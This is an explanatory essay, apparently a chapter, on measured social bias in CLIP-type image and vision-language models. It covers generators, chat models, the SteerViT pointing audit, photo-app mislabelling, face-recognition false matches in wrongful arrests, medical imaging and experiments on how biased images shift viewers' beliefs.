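Image generators with a CLIP text encoder allow a more revealing experiment, because researchers can edit the encoder without changing the rest of the generator. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, an image network uses the encoder's representation of the prompt to estimate the noise to remove.

*LightFair* (2025) first tested whether the encoder's associations match the pictures Stable Diffusion generates. For each of 80 occupations, the researchers measured how much closer the phrase "Photo portrait of a …" lay to pictures of one gender than to pictures of the other. They then generated 500 pictures per occupation. Occupations with a larger difference in distance tended to have a larger gender imbalance in their generated pictures.

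They also report that the image network amplifies the bias it receives. For six occupations, the neutral version leaned further towards one gender when they compared finished pictures than when they compared prompts. This evidence is weaker because it compares cosines between pictures with cosines between texts, and CLIP's training does not put those on a common scale.

Next, the researchers retrained only the text encoder, so that each neutral phrase was equally close to the average picture of every group. The generator used the original encoder for the first quarter of the steps, when the rough layout forms, and the retrained one for the rest, when details such as hair and facial features appear.

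| Bias in the pictures | Gender, before → after | Race, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.54 → 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 → 0.33 | 0.63 → 0.40 |

On this measure, 0 means the groups appear equally often. The measure is probably the difference between the two genders' shares, in which case 0.73 means about 86% of an occupation's pictures showed the same gender, and 0.30 means 65%. The improvement was less certain for prompts that people wrote in their own words, where gender bias in version 1.5 fell from 0.61 to 0.48 with a wide spread.

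Since only the encoder changed, the experiment proves that the encoder can control much of the bias, but not that the bias began there. The edited encoder may be compensating for associations that the image network learned from its own training pictures. Typing "a female doctor" also removes the male default without changing the image network, but that doesn't mean the word "doctor" caused the default.

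Isolating the encoder's effect by swapping it for another is difficult, because an image network learns to work with one particular encoder and usually needs retraining to work with another, which could change its biases as well. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different CLIP-type encoder from version 1.5 and more bias on both measures, but its image network also differs, so the added bias may not come from the encoder.

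Gender in the prompt also affects parts of the picture that contain no people. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) tested three Stable Diffusion models with sets of three prompts that differed only in their indication of gender. The resulting pictures also differed in their surroundings, including objects that the prompts hadn't mentioned. Counting the men and women in the pictures, as *LightFair* does, wouldn't detect these differences.

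### Chat models that accept pictures

Chat models may still be biased, even though Ramos and colleagues found no clear link to CLIP. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in 48 photographs of people at work to make ten versions of each, one for every combination of five races and two genders, keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They showed pairs of versions to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked who earned more, who was better educated or whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching.

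The models favoured the male versions on income, often ranking Black women last, but favoured the female versions on safety. Both questions used the same pictures, so no single measure of how positively an encoder represents women could predict both results. The experiment does not show which part of a model causes these differences.

To find out, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, used mediation analysis on individual layers. They took photographs of people with known occupations and asked a question such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", once with the right gender and once with the wrong one. The total effect is the difference in the model's confidence in "yes" between the two versions. They then ran the wrong-gender question again, replacing part of one layer's activity with the corresponding activity from the right-gender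 run. The table gives the resulting change in confidence as a percentage of the total effect, for photographs from the FACET and COCO collections.

| | Vision layers, FACET | Vision layers, COCO | Last language layer, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 34–35% | 23–24% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 78–79% | 63–64% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 44% | 48% | 60% |
| InstructBLIP, 7 billion | 0% | 0% | 27% |

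The paper summarises the vision share as about 30% for LLaVA-1.5 and 44 to 48% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, though the 30% figure fits only the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model. There are several reasons not to read these figures as the part of the bias that comes from CLIP.

The total effect doesn't measure bias, because a model that recognised everyone's gender correctly and had no stereotypes would also answer "yes" more confidently to the right question than to the wrong one. The percentages also aren't shares of a whole, because activity passes from one layer to the next and the same effect can appear in several layers. In the larger LLaVA-1.5 model, for example, one language layer reached 111% on FACET.

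The vision figures are also hard to explain. In LLaVA's standard design, the CLIP encoder receives the picture but not the question. Its activity should therefore be the same whichever gender the question names, and swapping that activity between the two versions of the question should change nothing. InstructBLIP's zeros fit this, but its vision layers did have an effect when the questions left out the occupation. Until someone explains these results, we can't use the percentages to judge how much bias chat models inherit from CLIP.

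Zhao and colleagues warn against using their scores to decide where to intervene. When they weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time, the scores were only loosely related to the change in measured bias (correlation 0.33). Weakening the layer with the second-highest score had almost no effect. Weakening the vision layers had a large effect, but perhaps only because a model that can't make out the picture tends to answer "no".

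In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four models on more than 800 generated images of people whose gender was impossible to make out. The images covered 15 occupations. When asked to describe the person, most of the models avoided gender. When asked to guess the gender, the models mostly answered "male", including for 88 to 97% of the hairdressers and 72 to 97% of the babysitters.

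The researchers then compared the models' internal representation of each image patch with words for men and women. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the representations were closer to the words for women in the middle layers, but this association faded or reversed before the models answered. Associations with men lasted to the end. Someone auditing only the middle layers would therefore have predicted the opposite of what the models answered.

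Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude from several checks that the associations originate in the vision encoder. Changing a construction worker's hat to pink roughly halved the association with men, so details of the picture affect it. A version of one model without instruction training showed a milder form of the same pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes from pretraining. When the models got only an occupation's name and no picture, the association with women grew in the late layers instead of fading.

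That goes a little too far, since the patches also pass through the language model's layers, and the fading happens there. The picture still supplies an association with women that affects the answer, though later layers counteract it. Removing the association from the patches in the middle layers made "female" answers rarer, and adding it could turn a "male" answer into "female", while adding a random change of the same size could not.

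### A bias that CLIP did not supply

Added parts can also create new associations. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* examined SteerViT, which highlights the part of a picture that best matches a typed phrase. Its main version combines DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions, with the text encoder RoBERTa, and does not contain CLIP. Six added layers let the phrase influence how the image encoder processes the picture. SteerViT's developers left both encoders unchanged and trained only these layers and a few small connecting parts.

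In one test, the auditors arranged computer-generated pictures of four women in a square. The women were identical except for their perceived race, and each appeared in every position. The phrase "the man" fits none of them, so a fair model would pick each woman a quarter of the time. SteerViT picked the Black woman 75.6% of the time. With the phrase "the person", the rate fell to 38.4%. The model correctly told women from men 94 to 99% of the time for every race, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this bias.

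Hair length and similar features explain only part of the effect. The Black woman remained the usual choice even when she had neither the shortest hair nor the most masculine appearance according to a CLIP model. The effect was weaker but still present in real photographs. In 100 pictures of groups of women that included a Black woman, a Black woman was selected for "the man" 61.0% of the time, compared with 42.0% expected by chance.

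| Model | Picks the Black woman for "the man" | Extra picks of the Black person for crime words over job titles |
|---|---|---|
| SteerViT with DINOv2 | 75.6% | 9.2 points |
| SteerViT with SigLIP | 55.2% | 4.5 points |
| SteerViT with SigLIP 2 | 46.8% | 4.3 points |
| CLIPSeg | 25.3% | −0.1 points |

The comparison doesn't fit well with the idea that these systems simply inherit their bias from CLIP. The version whose image encoder never learned from captions was the most biased, and the versions with CLIP-type encoders were less biased. CLIPSeg, an older tool built on CLIP, showed neither effect. But it had stronger gender stereotypes about occupations than SteerViT, so it was not less biased in general.

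The auditors traced the effect by giving different phrases to different layers. When only the last two of the six added layers received "the man" and the others received "the person", 98% of the excess remained. When the last two received "the person" and the others received "the man", 71% of the excess disappeared. The association with crime followed the same pattern. RoBERTa placed crime words no closer to "Black" than it placed job titles, and the words "criminal" and "thief" never occur in the 2.3 million phrases used to train the added layers.

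This is good evidence that the added layers link the words to the faces, but weaker evidence that they created the link, because DINOv2 represents race and gender, and the check on RoBERTa might miss an association that only the trained layers can use. One could not have predicted the result from the image encoder's behaviour without a phrase, since it then favoured the Black woman in only 21.6% of cases.

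SteerViT has to highlight something. It gives each patch i of the picture a score sᵢ and turns the scores into shares with a softmax, which always add up to 100%, even if the phrase is "the pizza" and there is no pizza. The auditors' repair, SafeSteer, adds one more option with a score of its own, s₀, which stands for pointing at nothing:

p(nothing) = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ))

They trained the model to choose this option for missing objects and for invisible qualities, such as criminality or religion. It still had to point for visible descriptions like "the police officer". They trained it to spread its attention evenly for phrases that gave no visual reason to prefer anyone, including "the man" among four women.

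SafeSteer cut the rate at which the phrase "the man" selected the Black woman from 75.6% to 29.4%. The improvement came from training the model to treat the four women alike; a version trained only to abstain still selected her 69.9% of the time. Abstention addressed the other problem, phrases that the model should not answer. The model trained with SafeSteer refused 99.8% of the sensitive words from its training and 62% of similar words it had not seen, and it refused none of the visible roles in the test. Its accuracy at finding described objects fell slightly, from 82.6% to 81.9%.

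The repair worked less well outside the arranged pictures. In real photographs, the model's excess matching of crime words to Black people fell only from 2.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The model selected no one for "the disabled person", a phrase absent from its training, but it still selected someone for "the immigrant" and "the Mexican".

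## Evidence from deployed systems and high-stakes uses

SteerViT singled out people in test pictures, which had no consequences for them. Harm to people is better documented in consumer products, shops and police work, but the best-known cases there involve other kinds of model or unidentified models.

### Photo apps that mistook people for animals

A couple of months after Google released its Photos app in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that it had labelled photographs of Black people "gorillas" (The New York Times, *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). CLIP can't have been involved, because OpenAI released it more than five years later.

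Google apologised. According to a Wired report cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, the company stopped the app from returning the word "gorilla", even for photographs of gorillas, but did not solve the underlying problem.

Google Photos was still blocking searches for primates eight years later. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) summarises a New York Times test of the app on 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. Searches for cats and kangaroos worked, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys found nothing, even though some of the pictures showed primates. Forty-four pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, but an app that can find kangaroos is unlikely to miss every ape and monkey by accident. The AI Incident Database's *Apparent Failure to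 Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software* reports that Apple's app also avoided labelling primates, Microsoft's OneDrive failed to identify any animals, and Amazon's app used labels that were too general.

Facebook made a similar mistake with video. A British tabloid posted a video showing Black men in altercations with white civilians and police officers, according to News4JAX's *Facebook sorry for 'primates' label on video of Black men* (2021). When it ended, Facebook automatically asked viewers whether they wanted to see more "videos about primates". Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reported that Facebook apologised in September 2021 and switched off its topic recommendation feature. Neither report names the model behind the message, so we can't say whether it resembled CLIP.

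### What blocking a word does

Suppose a photo app built on CLIP gives a portrait of a Black man a cosine similarity of 0.25 with "gorilla", 0.24 with "ape" and 0.23 with "person". With a scale factor of 100, "gorilla" gets the highest probability, 67%. If the developer deletes that label, "ape" gets 73%. If the developer deletes both, "person" gets 100% and the app appears fixed. But the portrait's embedding is unchanged, so any other feature that uses it, such as a search box where somebody types "silverback" or a tool that suggests topics for videos, starts from the same association.

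Blocking a label also hides whether the model still makes the error. Because Google Photos blocks the label "gorilla", a count of how often it gives Black people that label will be zero whether or not Google has retrained the model. OpenAI could report that CLIP gave a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces only because its researchers had included such labels among those CLIP could choose from.

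I still think the block is defensible as a way to protect users. People are insulted by what the app shows them, and being unable to find their zoo pictures is a minor inconvenience. The block also doesn't prove that the model is still bad. An app that processes a billion portraits and makes this mistake once in a million would insult a thousand people, and a company might reasonably find that too many.

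Blocking a label only prevents offensive errors that somebody has anticipated. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch showed that Google's image labelling service had applied the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer, but not to a version of the picture with lighter skin. A developer can't remove "gun" from a general-purpose labelling service as easily as "gorilla", because people have ordinary reasons to want guns labelled.

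### Error rates in face analysis and face recognition

Most research on unequal errors in commercial systems concerns either face analysis, which estimates a characteristic such as gender or age, or face recognition, which determines whether two photographs show the same person. Neither task requires a model like CLIP, and the systems below were built only for faces.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known study of face analysis. It tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by skin tone and gender. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but only 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Each product was at least 87% accurate overall, so the usual accuracy figure hid this gap. These results are for products from 2017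 and should not be taken as current error rates. A wrong guess about gender also does the person rather little harm unless somebody uses it to make a decision.

Face recognition, which has more serious uses, works much like a search with CLIP, except that the program compares the embeddings of two faces. If their similarity score exceeds a cut-off that the system's owner has chosen, the program reports a match. A false match occurs when the program matches images of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two images of the same person.

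The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms on photographs from government databases. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. In many of the algorithms, but not all, false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

*FRTE Demographics* describes NIST's current tests, in which the agency sets one cut-off for each algorithm so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people give a false match overall. NIST then compares pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using good frontal portraits. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, presents one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. The last column gives each rate multiplied by 10,000, the number of men in a hypothetical database.

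| Country of birth of both men | False match rate | False matches expected among 10,000 such men |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 0.4 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 2.7 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 6.3 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 6.5 |

The same cut-off gave about 15 times as many false matches between two Ghanaian men as between two Polish men. False matches between a Polish man and a Ghanaian man occurred in about one in a million comparisons or fewer. When this algorithm confuses two people, they usually come from the same region.

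NIST explains that similarity scores between pairs of different people can be generally higher in one group than in another, possibly because the training data contained too few people from that group. The same cut-off is then more lenient for the group with higher scores. The last column of the table assumes that a search compares separately against everyone in the database, but NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently and need their own tests.

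False non-matches have other causes and depend heavily on the picture, including whether the lighting suits dark skin and the camera suits a tall person's height. The group with the higher error rate can also differ. ITIF, a technology think tank, says in *The Critics Were Wrong* that most of the algorithms in NIST's earlier study had lower false non-match rates for Black men than for white men. It adds that some of the most accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. A large gap is therefore not inevitable, and a police force's choice of product matters, but gaps of this size still appear in Grother's figures from 2026.

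### How a match becomes an arrest

In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted 15 people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongfully arrested after relying on a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The statement is about Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers whom the ACLU represents. His case shows how many people have to act before a similarity score leads to an arrest.

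1. Police obtain a picture of a suspect. In Dillon's case these were grainy surveillance photographs of a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach.
2. Somebody runs the picture through a database. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office did this with a system that another sheriff's office operates for the whole state.
3. The program ranks the faces in the database, and people decide which candidate to pursue. The program offered Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match.
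4. Police look for confirmation. They put Dillon's photograph in a lineup with other people's, and a restaurant employee picked him.
5. An officer asks a court for a warrant. According to the lawsuit, police did not mention that an employee had called the suspect a "regular", or that a search of licence-plate records had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby.
6. Police make the arrest. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. The prosecutor later dropped the charges.

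The program is involved only in the third step, and its usual setting in investigations makes its result weaker evidence than the word "match" suggests. Grother distinguishes a search that returns only faces scoring above a cut-off from an investigative search, which sets the cut-off at zero and returns a list of candidates for people to review. An investigative search always produces a best candidate, even if the culprit isn't in the database. CLIP likewise produces a best label when it has to choose among labels that all fit badly. Poor pictures make the results less reliable, and Grother's talk includes an example in which very low resolution produced a high score for two different people.

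The lineup in the fourth step doesn't independently confirm the match, because the program chose the innocent person for his resemblance to the culprit. As an invented example, suppose witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police included him for some unrelated reason. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If software found the innocent man by his likeness, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.2. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology* (2026), attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind.

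In other cases an officer only compared the two photographs. This happened to Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where somebody had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts. A bank's investigator sent the suspect's picture to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but told police in the other two counties only that somebody had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail and lost her job.

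Better human checks, which required no knowledge of how the software works, might have prevented several of the arrests. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man police were looking for. In the case against Nijeer Parks, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

Most of the people on the list are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, though Kimberlee Williams and some others are white. Possible reasons include higher false match rates, databases with many mugshots of Black people, and more searches for Black suspects. Separating these causes would require data on how many searches police ran for each group and how those searches ended.

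The number of wrongful arrests is also unknown. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of Americans after a facial recognition search linked them to a crime, and that many never learn of the search because police seldom disclose it. Most of those hundreds may well have been guilty. The 15 known wrongful arrests are a minimum, and we can't calculate an error rate from them without a reliable total.

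At least one more case has since become public. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a Kentucky detective who arrested him for check fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He is not on the ACLU's April list, and the ACLU's June statement does not include Kentucky among the states with known cases, so his arrest would bring the total to at least 16.

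In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling only lets the case go ahead, and the detective denies wrongdoing. According to the complaint, the police department's policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads. Such a policy evidently does little unless someone enforces it. Detroit has gone further in a settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police wrongly arrested. Its officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup.

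The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for alleged repeat shoplifters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Because of false matches, staff confronted customers, banned some of them from stores and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Banned customers lost access to a shop that may also have been their pharmacy, which is a fairly clear allocative harm.

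### Why this is only an analogy for CLIP

A face recognition model learns from photographs sorted by identity to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. It is trained without captions, so its training does not teach it what people on the web write about Black men or women. It has no embeddings for words, so it cannot place a face near the word "criminal".

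Face recognition and CLIP therefore make different kinds of mistakes. Whether Robert Dillon is the man in the surveillance picture has a right answer, and a more accurate program would have been less likely to get it wrong. When someone uses CLIP to pick out which person in a shop looks like a shoplifter, the picture contains no right answer for a better encoder to find. Equal false match rates across groups would remove one important source of unfairness in face recognition, but even if CLIP labeled people in every group as shoplifters at the same rate, it would still be doing so without evidence.

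The wrongful arrests show that trained officers have sometimes acted on a similarity score without checking it, even when written policy forbade this and they had plenty of contrary evidence. I see no strong reason to expect more care from a recruiter or a moderator who uses a CLIP-type tool, since a mistake would seem less serious to them. This is an inference from similar human behaviour, however, and is not evidence about which groups CLIP would put at a disadvantage, or by how much.

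### CLIP-type models in medicine

The most direct evidence on CLIP-type models comes from medicine. CheXzero, a 2022 model, is OpenAI's CLIP trained further on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. It diagnoses by zero-shot classification, comparing an X-ray with a phrase such as "pneumonia" and its negation, "no pneumonia".

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, tested such models on five chest X-ray datasets from around the world. The models underdiagnosed marginalised groups more than board-certified radiologists did, meaning that they labelled a larger share of ill patients in those groups as healthy. The rates were higher still for some combinations of these groups, such as Black women. The models' embeddings also contained a good deal of demographic information.

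As with "doctor" and "nurse", a small shift in the embeddings would be enough to cause such a difference. If the X-ray embeddings of one group are 0.01 closer to "no pneumonia", an ill patient from that group may get a 38% probability of pneumonia where an equally ill patient from another group gets 62%. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would miss the first patient's pneumonia. A hospital could lower the cut-off, but this would cause more false alarms.

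Yang and colleagues did not show that the shift comes from web captions. A model would not learn most of the social information in a chest X-ray from holiday pictures and shop listings, and the radiologists' reports could easily have introduced their own biases. Disease may also look different, or be at a different stage, in patients who have had less access to doctors.

*FairCLIP* (2024), by Yan Luo and colleagues, paired eye scans of 10,000 patients with clinical notes and tested how well CLIP and BLIP-2 detected glaucoma. The models worked best for Asian patients, men, non-Hispanic patients and those whose preferred language was Spanish. This pattern does not fully match either the X-ray results or the stereotypes found on the web. Bias in one medical task seems to be a poor guide to bias in another, so each system needs to be tested separately.

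Both studies used stored images, and nobody's treatment depended on the models' answers, so the missed diagnoses harmed no patients. Such errors could harm patients if a hospital used a model to decide which scans doctors read first or don't read at all.

### Moderation and screening

Content filters make real decisions about what users see, but there is little evidence about how those decisions affect different social groups. The public release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 included a safety filter built on CLIP. Javier Rando and colleagues worked out how it operates in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter computes the CLIP embedding of each generated image and compares it with the embeddings of 17 sexual concepts. If the cosine similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's cut-off, the filter withholds the image.

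This filter is a working system that withholds images based only on CLIP's cosine similarities. If CLIP places harmless pictures of women closer to sexual concepts than comparable pictures of men, the filter will withhold more of the pictures of women. Rando and colleagues studied how the filter works and how people can get around it, but did not compare its errors by group. One could test this by running the filter on photographs of men and women in similar clothes at the beach and counting how many of each it blocks.

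Losing a generated picture is also a minor loss. The loss would matter more if a social network used the same method to remove a photographer's work or hide a shop's underwear advertisements, because people could lose income. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP's filter passed captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" less often, which is somewhat closer to suppression. But the filter decided what entered a training set, and the original pictures stayed on the web.

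The evidence on CLIP-type models screening people by photograph consists of simulations. The robot that packed the "criminal" block handled printed portraits. The chat models that guessed who earned more were answering researchers' questions, and no employer or landlord acted on the answers. Such tests can show that a system would treat people unequally if somebody used it this way, but not whether anybody has.

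Rite Aid is an example of a business screening people by their faces, but it was looking for specific people it already suspected, not for anyone who looked like a shoplifter.

### Tracing a loss to an embedding

None of these cases shows that a CLIP-type embedding caused someone to lose a job, a service or their liberty. The documented losses involved face recognition, while the evidence of bias in CLIP-type models comes from tests that did not affect anyone's life. Stable Diffusion's filter does use CLIP embeddings to make actual decisions, but without evidence that those decisions affected one group more than others.

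We can infer little from this gap about how common such losses are. Dillon and Osorio could sue because an arrest is hard to overlook and leaves records, but a job applicant whose photograph ranked 140th in a search will just not hear back. Even the recruiter may not know that the tool uses CLIP, since a company that buys image search from a supplier has little reason to ask about the encoder. Such information can also disappear quickly, as it did in Williams's case, where a single email turned a software result into a woman whom somebody had "recognized".

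To establish a case, an investigator would need to rebuild the path from the picture to the decision. That would take at least the following records:

- the name and exact version of the encoder, and of anything that processed its embeddings afterwards
- the picture as the system received it, together with the labels or search phrase and the cut-off in force that day
- the scores or ranking, including those of the people who did better
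- what the person who made the decision saw on the screen, what else they knew, and what they decided

With these, an investigator could run the system again and change one thing at a time. If an applicant who ranked 140th would have made the first page with a man's face and the same clothes and background, her perceived gender affected the ranking. Replacing the search phrase would show how much the ranking depended on its wording. Replacing the encoder is harder because a different model may need other cut-offs or a newly trained connector, but a plain search tool only needs its embeddings computed again.

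Showing that she would otherwise have ranked higher does not by itself prove that the ranking lost her an interview. The recruiter might have rejected her anyway, or might have found her through another search. To test this, an investigator would need the recruiter's records for many applicants, and would compare similar people ranked just above and just below the point where the recruiter stopped reading. If those just above it got far more interviews, the ranking probably made the difference.

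One person's case also can't establish a pattern of bias, because any system makes mistakes about people in every group. If a tool wrongly rejects 5% of men and 8% of women, a particular woman's rejection could easily have happened without any bias, and only the rates across a few thousand applicants would reveal the difference. To calculate those rates, companies would have to record applicants' gender and race, preferably as applicants describe them, and store this information apart from what recruiters see.

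## Experiments on people who see biased results

Biased image search results can keep someone from getting a job even if no program ranks the applicants. Suppose a manager searches for a picture of an engineer to put on a slide, and nearly all the results show men. The manager may underestimate how many engineers are women, and may then find a woman who applies for an engineering job slightly less convincing. A student who sees the same results may conclude that engineering is not for people like her and never apply. Rejecting the applicant for this reason would be an allocative harm. The student's case is harder to classify because nobody refuses her anything, but it is closer to what Fazelpour and Magnani call aspirational harm.

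Both stories depend on pictures changing what somebody believes or feels. Researchers can test this by changing only the mix of pictures.

### Estimates of who does a job

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, asked American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, what percentage of people in various occupations are women. Two weeks later, the same people saw a page of eight pictures for each occupation. The pictures came from real Google results, but the researchers had set the share of women. Participants chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation and then estimated the percentage again. The paper gives no number of participants for this experiment, but its statistics imply at least 200 pairs of estimates. In percentages, the fitted formula was

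later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × first estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the pictures

Replacing a page of men with a page of women raised the estimate by about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Real search results are rarely so lopsided. Kay and colleagues found that when women made up 50% of an occupation, they made up about 45% of its Google results. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa, Gan and colleagues, 2021) later put the figure at 42%. By the formula, that 8-point gap would lower a viewer's estimate by little more than half a point.

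### Belonging and hiring

Metaxa and colleagues also showed people search results for an occupation with different proportions of women and people of colour, then asked for their impressions of the occupation and whether they would feel they belonged in it. The answers depended on both proportions and on the viewer's own race and gender. An average over all viewers can therefore hide an effect on one group. For example, if a page of men made women feel they belonged less and men feel they belonged more, the two changes could cancel out.

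A sense of belonging can also change without any pictures of people. Metaxa-Kakavouli, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender-Inclusive Design*, made two web pages for the same introductory computer science course, with identical content but different styling. The masculine-looking page had a negative effect on young women. Because both pages gave the same facts about the course, an experiment that only collects estimates could miss this kind of effect.

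In the best-known experiment on hiring, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022, *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*) showed 130 Americans mock Google results for four little-known trades: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary. For each trade, a participant saw either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of each. The researchers had found roughly these ratios when they searched Google for "person" from different countries, with more men in the results where gender inequality was greater. Participants then looked at pictures of a man and a woman and chose one of them for a job in the trade.

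The published test statistics imply that participants chose the woman about 39% of the time after seeing the male-dominated page and 64% of the time after seeing the balanced one. That is a large effect for a single glance at a page. Vlasceanu and Amodio attribute about two thirds of it to a change in whether participants thought of the typical worker as a man or a woman. This estimate is less secure than the rest of the analysis, because the same people answered both questions within minutes and may have wanted their answers to be consistent.

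The paper describes the choices after the balanced page as more egalitarian, but 64% is slightly further from an even split than 39%. The page seems to have tilted choices towards women as well as removing a bias towards men.

Most of the change in beliefs also came from the balanced page. Before seeing any pictures, participants named a woman as the more likely worker less than 40% of the time. The balanced page raised this to 58%, while the male-dominated page lowered it to 31%, a change that was not significant. In a further experiment with 137 people, a page with 70% women changed answers about three times as much as a page with 90% men. People already assumed that most wig makers were men, so a page of mostly men gave them little new information.

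The effect in this experiment is probably larger than it would be in a real office. Participants knew almost nothing about these trades and had no CVs, so the mock results were their main evidence. Someone hiring a nurse or an accountant has already met many people in that job.

### Pictures compared with text

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), a nationally representative sample of 423 Americans did their own searches. One group looked up 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each. Another group looked up the same occupations and uploaded descriptions from Google News, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated an occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

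The researchers compared how far these ratings were from zero in either direction. The picture group's ratings were 0.06 farther from zero than those of the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded texts on a similar scale, so the difference in ratings was about a seventh as large as the difference in uploads. The groups differed much more on some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group.

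Participants then took an Implicit Association Test, the reaction-time test that researchers adapted into the association tests for embeddings. This version measured how much faster people paired men with science and women with the liberal arts than the reverse. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, a significant difference. Three days later, only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group.

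The direct comparison between the picture and text groups gives weaker evidence that pictures leave a lasting bias and text does not. Straight after the searches, the two groups differed by only 0.05, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive and rely mainly on the ratings.

### Pictures made by AI

Two sets of experiments published in 2025 used pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator with CLIP-type text encoders. Their results only partly agree with the earlier findings.

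In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) showed people six faces and then asked them to estimate a percentage, such as the share of men among American accountants or the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards. On three of the four questions, people who saw a stereotyped set gave higher estimates than people who saw no pictures. The exception was the share of white people among chefs, dietitians and journalists. More varied sets lowered the estimates on all four questions.

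AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower guesses as less biased, but they compared them with other people's guesses, not with the true percentages. One varied set had one face from each of six races, a mix that doesn't match any occupation in the United States, so a viewer who relied on it could become less accurate. The participants had also just described each person's beard, head covering or perceived race, which must have made it fairly clear what the final question was about.

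Some participants read that the pictures came from AI and others that they came from an artist, and this made no significant difference. If people respond to what a set of pictures shows and not to where it came from, findings from experiments with Google's pages should roughly apply to pages ranked by CLIP.

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) reports three larger studies, with 1,881 participants in total. Participants used what they believed was a new image generator. They selected prompts for 12 occupations, such as "physicist" and "nurse", and saw four pictures for each. Afterwards they took an Implicit Association Test that measured how strongly they linked men with brilliance. Higher scores in the table mean a stronger link.

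| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only, no people | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four people fit the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four fit the stereotype | 0.15 | – | – |
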